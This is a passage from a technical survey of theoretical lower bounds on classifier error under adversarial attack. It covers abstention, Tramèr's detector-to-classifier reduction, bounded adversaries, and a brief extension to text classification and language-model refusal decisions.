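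The floor with abstention at budget ε is therefore the ordinary floor at ε/2. For the eight inputs on a line, a budget of 0.6 forces three errors without abstention and none with it, while a budget of 1 forces three errors with or without it. Dohmatob's bound, which counted conflicts only between inputs within ε of each other, was too low for ordinary classifiers but is correct for classifiers that can abstain.

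Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves the general equivalence by converting a detector that is robust at ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. The search succeeds because the unaltered original, which the detector accepts, is within ε/2 of the input. Any point the search finds is within ε of the original, where the detector gives no wrong labels.

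The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but the conversion needs no extra training data, so it is a good way to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector with 90 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90 percent at 4/255, whereas the best classifier known in 2021 that used no extra data had about 79 percent. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. He also extends the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues to detectors, but he inverts the factor of two. A limit on classifiers at budget ε becomes a limit on detectors at 2ε, and he gives it as ε/2.

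*Playing it Safe* (2019) describes the simplest abstention scheme, which rejects any input too close to the decision boundary. This stops some attacks that would have succeeded, but it also rejects some clean inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for two classes that a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness remains whichever region the classifier rejects.

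The factor of two applies to adversaries limited by distance. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that can move an input's features any distance, but only along a random direction. This adversary often fools a classifier that must always answer. In a large enough ball around the data, some class occupies at most half of the volume, so a long random step from an input of that class leaves its region about half of the time. A classifier that answers only within a distance τ of a training example is much harder to fool, because the random line has to pass within τ of an example of another class. If that example is a distance $r$ away in $n$ dimensions, the chance is on the order of $(\tau/r)^{n-1}$. The result assumes that a move of any length in feature space preserves the true label,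 which is a much stronger form of the proximity assumption.

### Adversaries with limited knowledge or computing power

Hiding the classifier from the adversary doesn't lower the minimum error for two classes, because the optimal attack of Bhagoji and colleagues doesn't depend on the classifier. The adversary needs to know the two distributions, and for a finite dataset it can find the coupling quickly by matching. With three or more classes, hiding a deterministic classifier can help, as in the triangle example, where any two of the three points can be perturbed to the same input but all three cannot.

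Limits on computing power can matter when harmful inputs exist but are hard to find. Suppose each input consists of a serial number, a label and a digital signature on both, and the adversary can change everything except the serial number. If either label can occur with any serial number, an adversary with unlimited computing power can turn each input into a valid one of the other class, so the floor on error is one half even if the classifier can abstain. An adversary with too little computing power to forge signatures can only spoil them. A classifier that rejects bad signatures then makes no errors, but one that must answer has to guess, because the adversary can erase the label. Photographs carry no signatures, so the example shows only that the floor for an unlimited adversary can overstate what a real one can do.

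### Text

The transport theorem applies to text as well as images. A message's neighbourhood can be every version of it that an attacker can produce by permitted edits, and two messages of different classes conflict if those edits can make them identical. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the error under attack for any two-way decision, such as whether a language model should answer a request or refuse it.

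The answer depends heavily on which edits the attacker may make. If the attacker may only append words, two messages can become identical only when one is the beginning of the other. A set of requests without such pairs has a lower bound on error of zero, however long the added text, so an appended attack that succeeds on those requests doesn't show that the error was unavoidable. If the attacker may swap each word for a near-synonym, "a decent film" and "a mediocre film" might both become "a passable film", and a review classifier has to get one of them wrong.

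The proximity assumption is even more fragile for text than for images, because freely replacing a single word can turn "good" into "bad". Tramèr and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to reverse the meaning of documents with as few changes as possible. Any lower bound for text would need a similar check on whether its permitted edits can reverse the meaning. The lower bounds that Bhagoji and colleagues, Pydi and Jog, Dai and colleagues, and García Trillos and colleagues computed on real data are all for images, so they don't indicate how large a language model's unavoidable error might be.
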